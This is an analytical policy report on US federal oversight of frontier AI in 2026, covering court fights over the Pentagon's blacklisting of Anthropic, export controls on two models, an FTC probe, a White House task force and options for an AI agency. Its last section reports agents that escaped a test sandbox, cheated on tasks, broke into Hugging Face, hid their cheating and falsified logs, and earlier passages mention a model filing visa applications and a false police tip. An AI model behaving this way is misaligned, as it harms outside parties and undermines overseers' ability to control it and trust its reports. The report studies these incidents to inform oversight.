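Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case about section 3252. She provisionally blocked the designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August as unconstitutional retaliation. She called the record behind the government's actions "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

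Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which ruled for the government by 2–1 on 25 September. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, the majority read "manipulate" to mean little more than operate or control, without requiring bad intent. On this reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk because it is able and willing to enforce limits on how the military uses its product. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA also objects that the ruling could allow the law to be used to coerce suppliers.

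The courts disagreed partly because the appeals judges deferred more to the Pentagon on national security. Both rulings can be in force at once because they concern different designations. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

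The designation probably did little for safety and may have harmed it. Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June amid the dispute, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Trump had put the NSA in charge of deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities. The appeals ruling also gives developers a reason to drop limits on risky military uses of their models.

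### NSPM-11 and its terms for suppliers

On 5 June 2026 Trump made the Pentagon's position in the dispute a general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It has several consequences for companies that supply them with AI:

- Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
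- The systems must be reliable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously.
- Developers and agencies may not build or use them to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.
- Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. This includes work as a subcontractor. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

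The memorandum directs only agencies, so the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects companies to encounter these terms mainly in contracts. A developer that sells nothing to these agencies, directly or through others, has no new duties.

The ban on remote shutdowns makes military sense, since a commander should not lose a system during an operation because its supplier objects to the mission. But developers sometimes discover dangerous behavior only after releasing a model. If a developer learned that a model used to analyze intelligence had started to deceive its operators, the developer could not withdraw the model itself and would have to persuade officials to act. The required testing could make up for this if agencies are as good as the developer at finding such problems, which seems unlikely for now.

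The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct", so a supplier cannot know how many disagreements would end its contracts. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties and privacy.

### The block on wider Mythos access

On 30 April 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic had withheld from the public. The White House's legal basis, if any, is unclear. It may not have needed one, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and had good reason to avoid another confrontation.

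Limiting access had a plausible security reason, since each additional organization could leak or misuse the model. But a wider release would have helped more organizations find and repair their own flaws. The restraint did not last long, and on 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with additional safeguards.

### The June ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

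Three days after that release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

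Anthropic described the letter as an export control directive based on "national security authorities", but did not name a regulation. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Under longstanding export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, which would explain the order's scope. Commerce can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia and may have done here. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

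A report by Amazon researchers describing a way around Fable 5's safeguards led to the export controls, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a workaround. The US government, the British AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a method that defeated them broadly.

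Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find such a method eventually, but argued that no developer could do better. It wrote that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a good argument against that standard, but other models may have posed less risk than Fable 5 when someone got past their safeguards. Anthropic's account is also incomplete, because the government may have had concerns that it did not share.

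The Commerce Department lifted the ban in two steps. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, and about 100 organizations regained access. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it removed the remaining controls, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).

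It is hard to tell whether this agreement improved safety. On the day of the ban, Anthropic said it was already monitoring Fable 5 to detect and stop attacks quickly. The agreement may have added better methods or earlier warnings to the government, but its public description is too vague to show this.

Trump had signed the June order on voluntary testing only ten days before the ban. The order's clause against licensing applied just to the testing program, so it did not prevent Commerce from using export controls to take a model off the market.

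### The FTC and broken safety promises

The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, whatever technology a company uses. It has long been interested in what AI companies say about their products. In an earlier investigation, it demanded that OpenAI hand over its public statements about the risks and limitations of its products, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

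The FTC's current investigation began in the summer of 2026, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October, as Anthropic was pitching its stock market listing to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic had warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and could force it to change its models' design (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). By early December the FTC had not announced any charges.

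A broken safety promise could count as deception. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, but no audit had taken place, the FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. A business choosing a model might well care about an audit. A claim to have "robust internal controls", the phrase in the September pledge, would be much harder to prove false because it is vague.

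The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind. It first obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. In November 2011 the agency accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and announced a settlement with the company. The FTC made the order final the next year, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating it. The same approach could eventually lead to large penalties for an AI company that breaks its promises, but it might take years.

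Under its power over deceptive claims, the FTC has more to enforce against a company that makes detailed safety promises than against one that makes none, so a cautious lawyer might advise saying less. The FTC's power over unfair practices can partly correct this because it does not depend on a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2015, a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to use this power against the hotel company Wyndham over weak computer security. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to have a "reasonable" security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order telling a developer to make its models safe would probably have the same problem.

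FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has political as well as legal reasons to be interested in these companies. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that Ferguson has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. He also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which deals directly with the same companies. His accusation and his role make it harder to see the FTC as an independent judge, though they do not make the investigation improper.

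### Incident reports and criminal law

The Super Intelligence Force went further after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had misused government websites. The model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, none of which the department processed. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had also submitted a false tip about a homicide. On 9 October the task force told all AI companies that reporting and correcting such incidents was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which mentioned an agreement with the companies but cited no statute and specified no penalties.

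A duty to report incidents is one of the more useful rules the government could have. But without a legal basis, the task force would have trouble enforcing it against a company that refused to report. There is also no published definition of an incident, so a company has to guess whether a minor error in testing counts.

The June order tells prosecutors to prioritize AI-aided hacking, and they have to rely on existing statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 to do so. That law's main hacking offenses require someone to intentionally access a computer without permission. A criminal who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network is as guilty as one who does it by hand.

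Intent is much harder to prove when an agent breaks in without instructions, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if employees knew an agent was attacking someone and let it continue. Prioritizing prosecution may therefore deter some criminals, but gives developers little new reason to contain their own models.

### Rules compared with case-by-case decisions

The government could also control dangerous models through a statute that applies the same requirements to every large developer. California's SB 53 is a modest example, and the table compares it with the main federal actions.

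| | Warning | Who was covered | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply-chain designation | Three days to accept new contract terms | Anthropic | Two courts, which disagreed after six to seven months |
| June 2026 ban | Apparently none in writing | Two Anthropic models | Negotiation with Commerce; limited review in court |
| FTC investigation | Several months so far, without announced charges | OpenAI and Anthropic, with more companies to follow | Courts can review demands and any later order |
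| California's SB 53 | About three months between signing and taking effect | All developers above its thresholds | Courts can review the law and any penalties |

Companies can prepare for a published rule, but Anthropic had none to consult on how good its safeguards had to be before it released Fable 5. Its competitors still had none after the ban ended. Anthropic wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company would benefit from such a process, but so would any other developer planning a release.

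Equal treatment is also harder to check without a general standard. The administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, so Anthropic was not its only target. But it apparently imposed no comparable ban on OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, although the attack did more visible damage than the weakness in Fable 5. There may be a good explanation; for example, the attack involved an unreleased model. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the difference was due to the risk or to Anthropic's quarrel with the administration.

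Just Security argues that decisions of this kind let the executive avoid ordinary rulemaking and, as far as possible, the courts, and that they suit large companies with access to the White House. Anthropic's experience suggests that even one of the industry's most valuable companies can lose its contracts and its best product for a time if it falls out of favor.

Someone who dislikes regulation might still prefer a published rule to action under existing powers. A reporting law specifies which documents a company must file. The June ban removed a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, three days after its release, and the government never fully explained why. The threat of such action can also influence companies that never receive a letter, because they do not know what might prompt one.

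Occasional intervention may delay the industry less in total than a rule that applies to every company all the time. At the recent pace of about 24 new frontier models a year, a mandatory two-week review of each would add up to 48 weeks of delay a year across the industry. The June ban lasted less than three weeks and affected one company. This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's burden, since companies could plan for a review and use the time for other preparations.

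Defenders of discretion also argue that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. Congress could hardly have described the weakness in Fable 5 in advance, and Commerce acted within days of the model's release. The appeals court similarly found that balancing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job at the Pentagon. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to develop policy through individual cases, partly because they cannot foresee every problem.

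But that approach works best when agencies explain their decisions, so that each case gives the next company some guidance. Commerce has not published a comparable explanation for the June ban. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual law for challenging agencies in court, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Even when courts can fully review a decision, a company may lose customers for months before it wins.

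Existing powers also apply at the wrong stages of a model's development and use. Export controls restrict who gets access to a model, procurement law governs what the government buys, and the FTC mainly protects consumers. None gives officials a general power to examine a model during training or to stop a developer from using it internally. Export controls on foreign access would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI.

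A statute can allow quick decisions and still protect the company. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate board to review whether the emergency is real, and the board must rule within five days. A similar law for AI would have let Commerce stop Fable 5 on 12 June, but Anthropic could have had an independent ruling by about 19 June, well before the ban ended. The board would need members who understand frontier models and are cleared to see the government's evidence.

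## An AI czar, a task force or a dedicated agency

An emergency power like the one over airlines needs an agency to use it, and no federal agency has general responsibility for AI models. Under Trump, AI policy has come mainly from a few White House officials and, since October 2026, from a task force whose members have other jobs. They can advise the president and coordinate agencies, but the law doesn't require developers to follow their advice.

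### David Sacks as AI czar

AI czar is an informal title. No statute defines the job, and the Senate does not confirm whoever holds it. In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, to coordinate policy on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a special government employee, a category for people who expect to work for the government for at most 130 days in a 365-day period. Such employees can keep outside jobs, and Sacks stayed at his firm, Craft Ventures.

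A criminal statute bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. The White House can waive the ban if it judges an employee's financial interests too small to affect their work, and in 2025 it gave Sacks waivers for both cryptocurrency and AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in digital assets. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments among his holdings, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied using the job to benefit himself.

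The count does not measure the value of those stakes, and many may have been tiny. But Sacks could not have avoided the conflict by staying out of decisions about particular companies, as an official with one large holding can, because he was shaping a policy that affected nearly every AI company at once.

He left the post in March 2026, saying he had used up his days as a special government employee. Since then he has co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of mostly outside experts and executives. His phone call stopped the signing of the May testing order about two months after he gave up the czar title, which suggests that his influence depended more on access to Trump than on the job.

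### The White House science office

Michael Kratsios has a firmer legal position. He directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress created in 1976, and the Senate confirmed him in March 2025. He was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and later an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

The office advises the president and coordinates research across agencies. Its budget is roughly $8 million a year, and it borrows many of its staff from elsewhere in government. It has no power to regulate AI companies, but it had a leading role in the AI Action Plan, and Kratsios has since gained influence over the government's testing center.

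That center, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to co-manage it around April. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes the center as an "independent division" of the department, but no statute protects that independence, so Lutnick could share control of it without asking Congress.

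### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who remains director of national intelligence. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks are also members (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is separate from the Justice Department's two AI task forces. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

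Clayton's main job gives him some advantages. He can see what the intelligence agencies know about foreign AI programs, and one of them, the NSA, decides which models the June order on testing covers. He also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how the government oversees company audits. But he must coordinate 18 intelligence organizations, and the law gives his office no authority over how American companies build AI. Intelligence agencies also keep most of their work secret, which is a drawback when the government has told the public little about AI.

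The members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have privately encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that a slowdown or new rules would reduce competition. Curi calls Clayton the new AI czar and expects him to hold the group together. Kupor told her there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else on the need to win.

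The task force has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities and work out what the federal government should be responsible for. Counting from the announcement, the report would be due on 1 February 2027. However, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the 120 days began when the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February.

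### What the task force has done

Its first action was the October demand that AI companies report and fix incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the administration to gain more power over the companies. The meeting on 15 October was more cautious. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan, but they divided up the work:

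- Clayton and Cairncross lead a working group on the September pledge.
- Michael is building the system through which companies will report break-ins, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems.
- Kupor told Curi he would start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

Michael is an awkward choice to receive incident reports because the Pentagon buys AI from some of these companies and has been fighting Anthropic in court since March. A company may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to a customer, especially one that can declare the company a supply-chain risk. By contrast, pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and has collected these reports since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them promptly.

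The task force also asked the president's science council for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Sacks and Kratsios chair the council, and the members Trump named in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both men signed the September pledge, so the council could end up assessing how well its own members control their models. They do know the technology, and others could judge the report's conclusions if the council published its evidence.

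Stan reported that Clayton, his three vice chairs and Kratsios attended the December meeting that set the first deadlines for the September pledge. In its statement on the meeting, the White House also said that recent discoveries in cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That may well be true, but outside cryptographers would need the technical analysis to check it.

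Kupor and other officials think the pledge has more legal force than it seems to. Curi reports that they believe outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law that rival ordinary government oversight. The argument has some merit, because a company that hides a bad audit from investors risks a fraud case, and directors can face lawsuits for ignoring safety. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed a shareholder to sue directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

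But securities laws protect investors. A company could truthfully tell investors that its models might attack hospitals, and then release the models anyway. A hospital that was attacked could not sue under these laws unless it had bought or sold the company's shares.

Kupor also defended the lack of new legislation. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it. He suggested the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies, but said it was too early to know.

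Task forces often produce long reports with little effect. House leaders created one on AI in 2024, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its report contained 66 findings and 85 recommendations, according to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety since then. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, was more effective. It had its own staff, and Congress put several of its recommendations into the annual defense bill.

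Congress can also create a task force by statute. A bill in the 2023–24 Congress would have set one up to look for gaps in AI policy and law. The president would have chosen its chair and vice chair from among the members. Such a group would not depend on a president's decision to create it, but would still only give advice.

### The case for a dedicated agency

In 2026, CAISI tested models, the NSA decided which ones had dangerous hacking skills, another part of the Commerce Department banned foreign access to two of them, the Federal Trade Commission investigated their developers, and the task force asked for incident reports. Each saw part of the problem, whereas a single agency could combine test results with incident reports and inspections and notice, for example, that three companies had made the same mistake.

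Supporters of an agency also want it to have legal powers and continuity. It could demand documents instead of requesting them, publish the standards it applies, and keep experienced staff when a president leaves. Companies could appeal its decisions in court.

Kupor's warning about fixed knowledge is a good objection to a statute that lists technical thresholds, but a weaker one to an agency, since Congress usually creates agencies because it expects the details to change. However, agencies also move slowly, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore have to state clearly what an AI agency may do, including whether it can stop a release.

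The agency would not have to be enormous. Suppose companies release 24 frontier models a year and a team of 15 people spends six weeks on each. That is 2,160 person-weeks a year, or about 48 full-time staff. If each costs $400,000 a year including overhead, the total is about $19 million before computing costs. This is more than CAISI's budget of about $15 million, but it is only about $800,000 per model, which developers could easily pay in fees.

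Hiring those people would be harder. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, and leading AI researchers earn many times that. Congress could allow higher pay, as it did for the SEC in 2002, but the increase probably wouldn't be enough to match the top offers from AI companies.

### Who proposes which design

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to the Senate a new **licensing body** for AI development above a certain level of capability. It could revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a framework that September. Altman later changed his mind and told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A licensing body would have the clearest power to prevent a dangerous release but would also cause the most delay.

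**A body that accredits private auditors.** In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments set safety goals and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licenses of those that failed to meet the goals. In 2025, Dean Ball, who later helped write the AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary version in which developers that earned private certification would get protection from some lawsuits. This design draws on private-sector salaries and expertise, but it works only if the government can tell which auditors are too lenient.

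Congress could write CAISI, the federal AI testing center, into law and give it a steady budget. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organizations asked Congress to do this for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, and the AI publication Transformer has since argued for doing the same with CAISI. This would be the quickest option because the center would keep its staff and its agreements with developers. It would still need a company's permission to test an unreleased model unless Congress also gave it new powers.

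**AI units in existing regulators.** The House task force favored this approach, Britain adopted a version of it in 2023, and Kupor has raised it as a possibility. It makes sense for many uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration understands medical devices, and bank regulators have issued guidance on the risks of financial models since 2011. But a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any single industry. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, the incident didn't involve any product that the FDA or bank regulators oversee.

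The table compares a dedicated agency with the three arrangements that the Trump administration has used.

| | AI czar | Super Intelligence Force | CAISI | Dedicated agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | The president's choice | The president's announcement and the group's charter | A Commerce Department decision | A statute |
| Power to make rules | None | None | None, but it can write voluntary guidance | Yes, if Congress grants it |
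| Power to compel information | None | None of its own, though some members' agencies have it | None; it relies on agreements | Yes, if Congress grants it |
| Budget | None of its own | None announced | About $15 million in 2026 | Up to Congress; possibly fees from industry |
| Technical staff | A few advisers | People from members' agencies | A small team of testers | Potentially hundreds |
| Independence from industry | Depends on the person; Sacks kept many investments | Mixed; Sacks is a member, and it works closely with the companies | Its testers are officials, but companies can withdraw access | Congress can restrict conflicts of interest, but capture is still possible |
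| Survival past a change of president | Only if the next president wants a czar | Unlikely, since its task is temporary | Survived in 2025 under a new name, but has no legal protection | Only Congress can abolish it, though a president can weaken it |

### What earlier czars achieved

In June 1973 President Richard Nixon appointed John Love, the governor of Colorado, to coordinate energy policy. Love had few powers of his own and resigned after about five months, complaining that he could hardly get Nixon's attention. His successor, William Simon, took over just after Congress passed a law that let the government allocate oil during the Arab embargo, so he could tell companies where to send fuel.

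Those powers did not guarantee good decisions. The government allocated gasoline largely according to past sales, so drivers in some cities waited for hours while rural and vacation areas had plenty. Anyone who fears a powerful AI regulator could reasonably cite this example.

The best argument for a czar is Ron Klain's work coordinating the American response to Ebola from October 2014 to February 2015. He had no medical background and no power to issue rules. But the health agencies already had the experts and legal authority they needed, and Congress added about $5.4 billion, so his main task was to make the agencies work together. An AI czar has much less to coordinate, because no agency has general authority over frontier models.

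Congress sometimes makes a czar's position permanent, as it did in 1988 when it created the Office of National Drug Control Policy, whose director reviews other agencies' drug budgets. The office has lasted through every change of president since then, but that does not prove it has succeeded. More than 100,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2021.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Both supporters and opponents of an AI agency often compare AI to nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission originally both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the promotion weakened the regulation, and in 1974 Congress split the commission and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). CAISI has a milder version of the same problem, since Lutnick told it to test American companies' models and also to help those companies innovate.

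Critics who say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stifled its industry are partly right. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor design, and final certification came about six years after it applied. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a review ended.

However, slower growth in electricity demand and expensive borrowing did more than the NRC to cause the industry's collapse in the 1970s. Utilities canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Most of the delay at the Vogtle plant in Georgia also came after the NRC's review. The NRC took about four years to approve two new reactors there, and the builders then needed another twelve to finish the second one, at a total cost of around $35 billion.

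The NRC has also been too lenient at times. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so workers could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced the delay.

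These failures need different remedies. Congress could give an AI agency a deadline of, say, 30 days for each review and require it to publish its reasons when it overrules its own inspectors. A deadline would limit delay but could encourage leniency, because a rushed reviewer may find it easier to approve a model than to prove it dangerous.

### Competition and capture

The Civil Aeronautics Board is a clear case of an agency harming competition. It decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start major domestic airlines and approved none. Thierer (2024) told Congress that older regulatory models of this kind "constrained entrepreneurialism and competition", and that digital technologies flourished because lawmakers let them be "born free".

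Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board at the end of 1984, but it kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. Flying became cheaper and kept getting safer. An AI agency could similarly judge whether a model is safe without deciding how many companies the market needs. It could still limit competition if its safety requirements were so expensive that only the largest companies could meet them.

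### Private auditors and credit ratings

Private overseers have also been captured by the companies they oversee. In 1975 the SEC began officially recognizing certain credit rating agencies, which were paid mostly by the companies selling the securities they rated. Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006, and it later downgraded 83% of them. A rating agency that was too strict could lose customers to a rival, and AI companies could likewise choose auditors who are lenient.

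A strong public inspector can reduce this problem. The board that Congress created after Enron to inspect company auditors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023. It deliberately picks riskier audits, so the figure overstates the rate across all audits. Without the inspections, investors would have known little about those deficiencies. An accrediting body for AI auditors would need the same power to inspect their files.

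The nuclear industry is a more hopeful example of self-policing. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced operators to inspect each plant and reports the results to the chief executive of the company that runs it. For years the institute warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping in the control room and shut the plant down. The institute then pressed the owner's board for changes, and senior executives left. Trump's pledge is not backed by a regulator that could shut a company down.

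### How long an agency lasts

Creating an agency by statute does more to protect its existence than its work. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but in February 2025 its acting director told employees to stop nearly all work. That year Trump also fired one member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law said a president could remove FTC commissioners only for cause. A president who disliked an AI agency's decisions could treat it the same way.

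Congress can make an agency harder to weaken. Fees from developers would protect its budget from annual cuts, and a legal duty to publish test results would give outsiders grounds to sue if it stopped. Sharing the work with accredited auditors also helps, because they could continue their inspections even if the agency's leaders did nothing, as long as the law still required companies to hire them.

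Speed may matter as much as durability. The consumer bureau opened a year after Congress created it and could take over staff and powers from existing regulators. A new AI licensing body would have to hire experts, write rules and probably defend them in court before it could refuse a license. Congress could first give CAISI's existing testers the power to demand access to models, then add licensing later if the test results showed a need.

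## Which AI risks federal oversight reached in 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This is probably the best-documented case of AI models harming an outside company without anyone telling them to, so it is a good test of how federal oversight responds when something goes wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to see their full abilities. The test environment was supposed to be closed off from the internet. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, where they took login credentials and copied four private collections of code.

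Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion and that the company had shut the attackers out and told law enforcement. The company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI took longer, although it had received several warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about one of the hacking tests, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system. It took the system offline, made some repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

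Another alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI connected it to the attack the next day, when it compared evidence with Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a different account, in which OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but in both accounts Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

### Who had to be told

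OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to report the attack to the federal government. There are no federal requirements to report on internal models or incidents, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They think the attack probably also fell below the thresholds in state laws. California's SB 53, for example, generally counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's agents did try to hide their cheating, so California could argue that this part applied, but OpenAI would have to judge that for itself before reporting.

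The August federal testing framework included no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

### The outside investigation

The only independent account of the agents' behavior exists because OpenAI agreed to it. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI chose the dates they would examine and could redact anything not already public. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response and planned repairs. METR took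 no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigation still produced valuable findings from more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs. OpenAI had first said that the agents were after the test answers, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, which is a bad sign for any auditor who plans to rely on logs.

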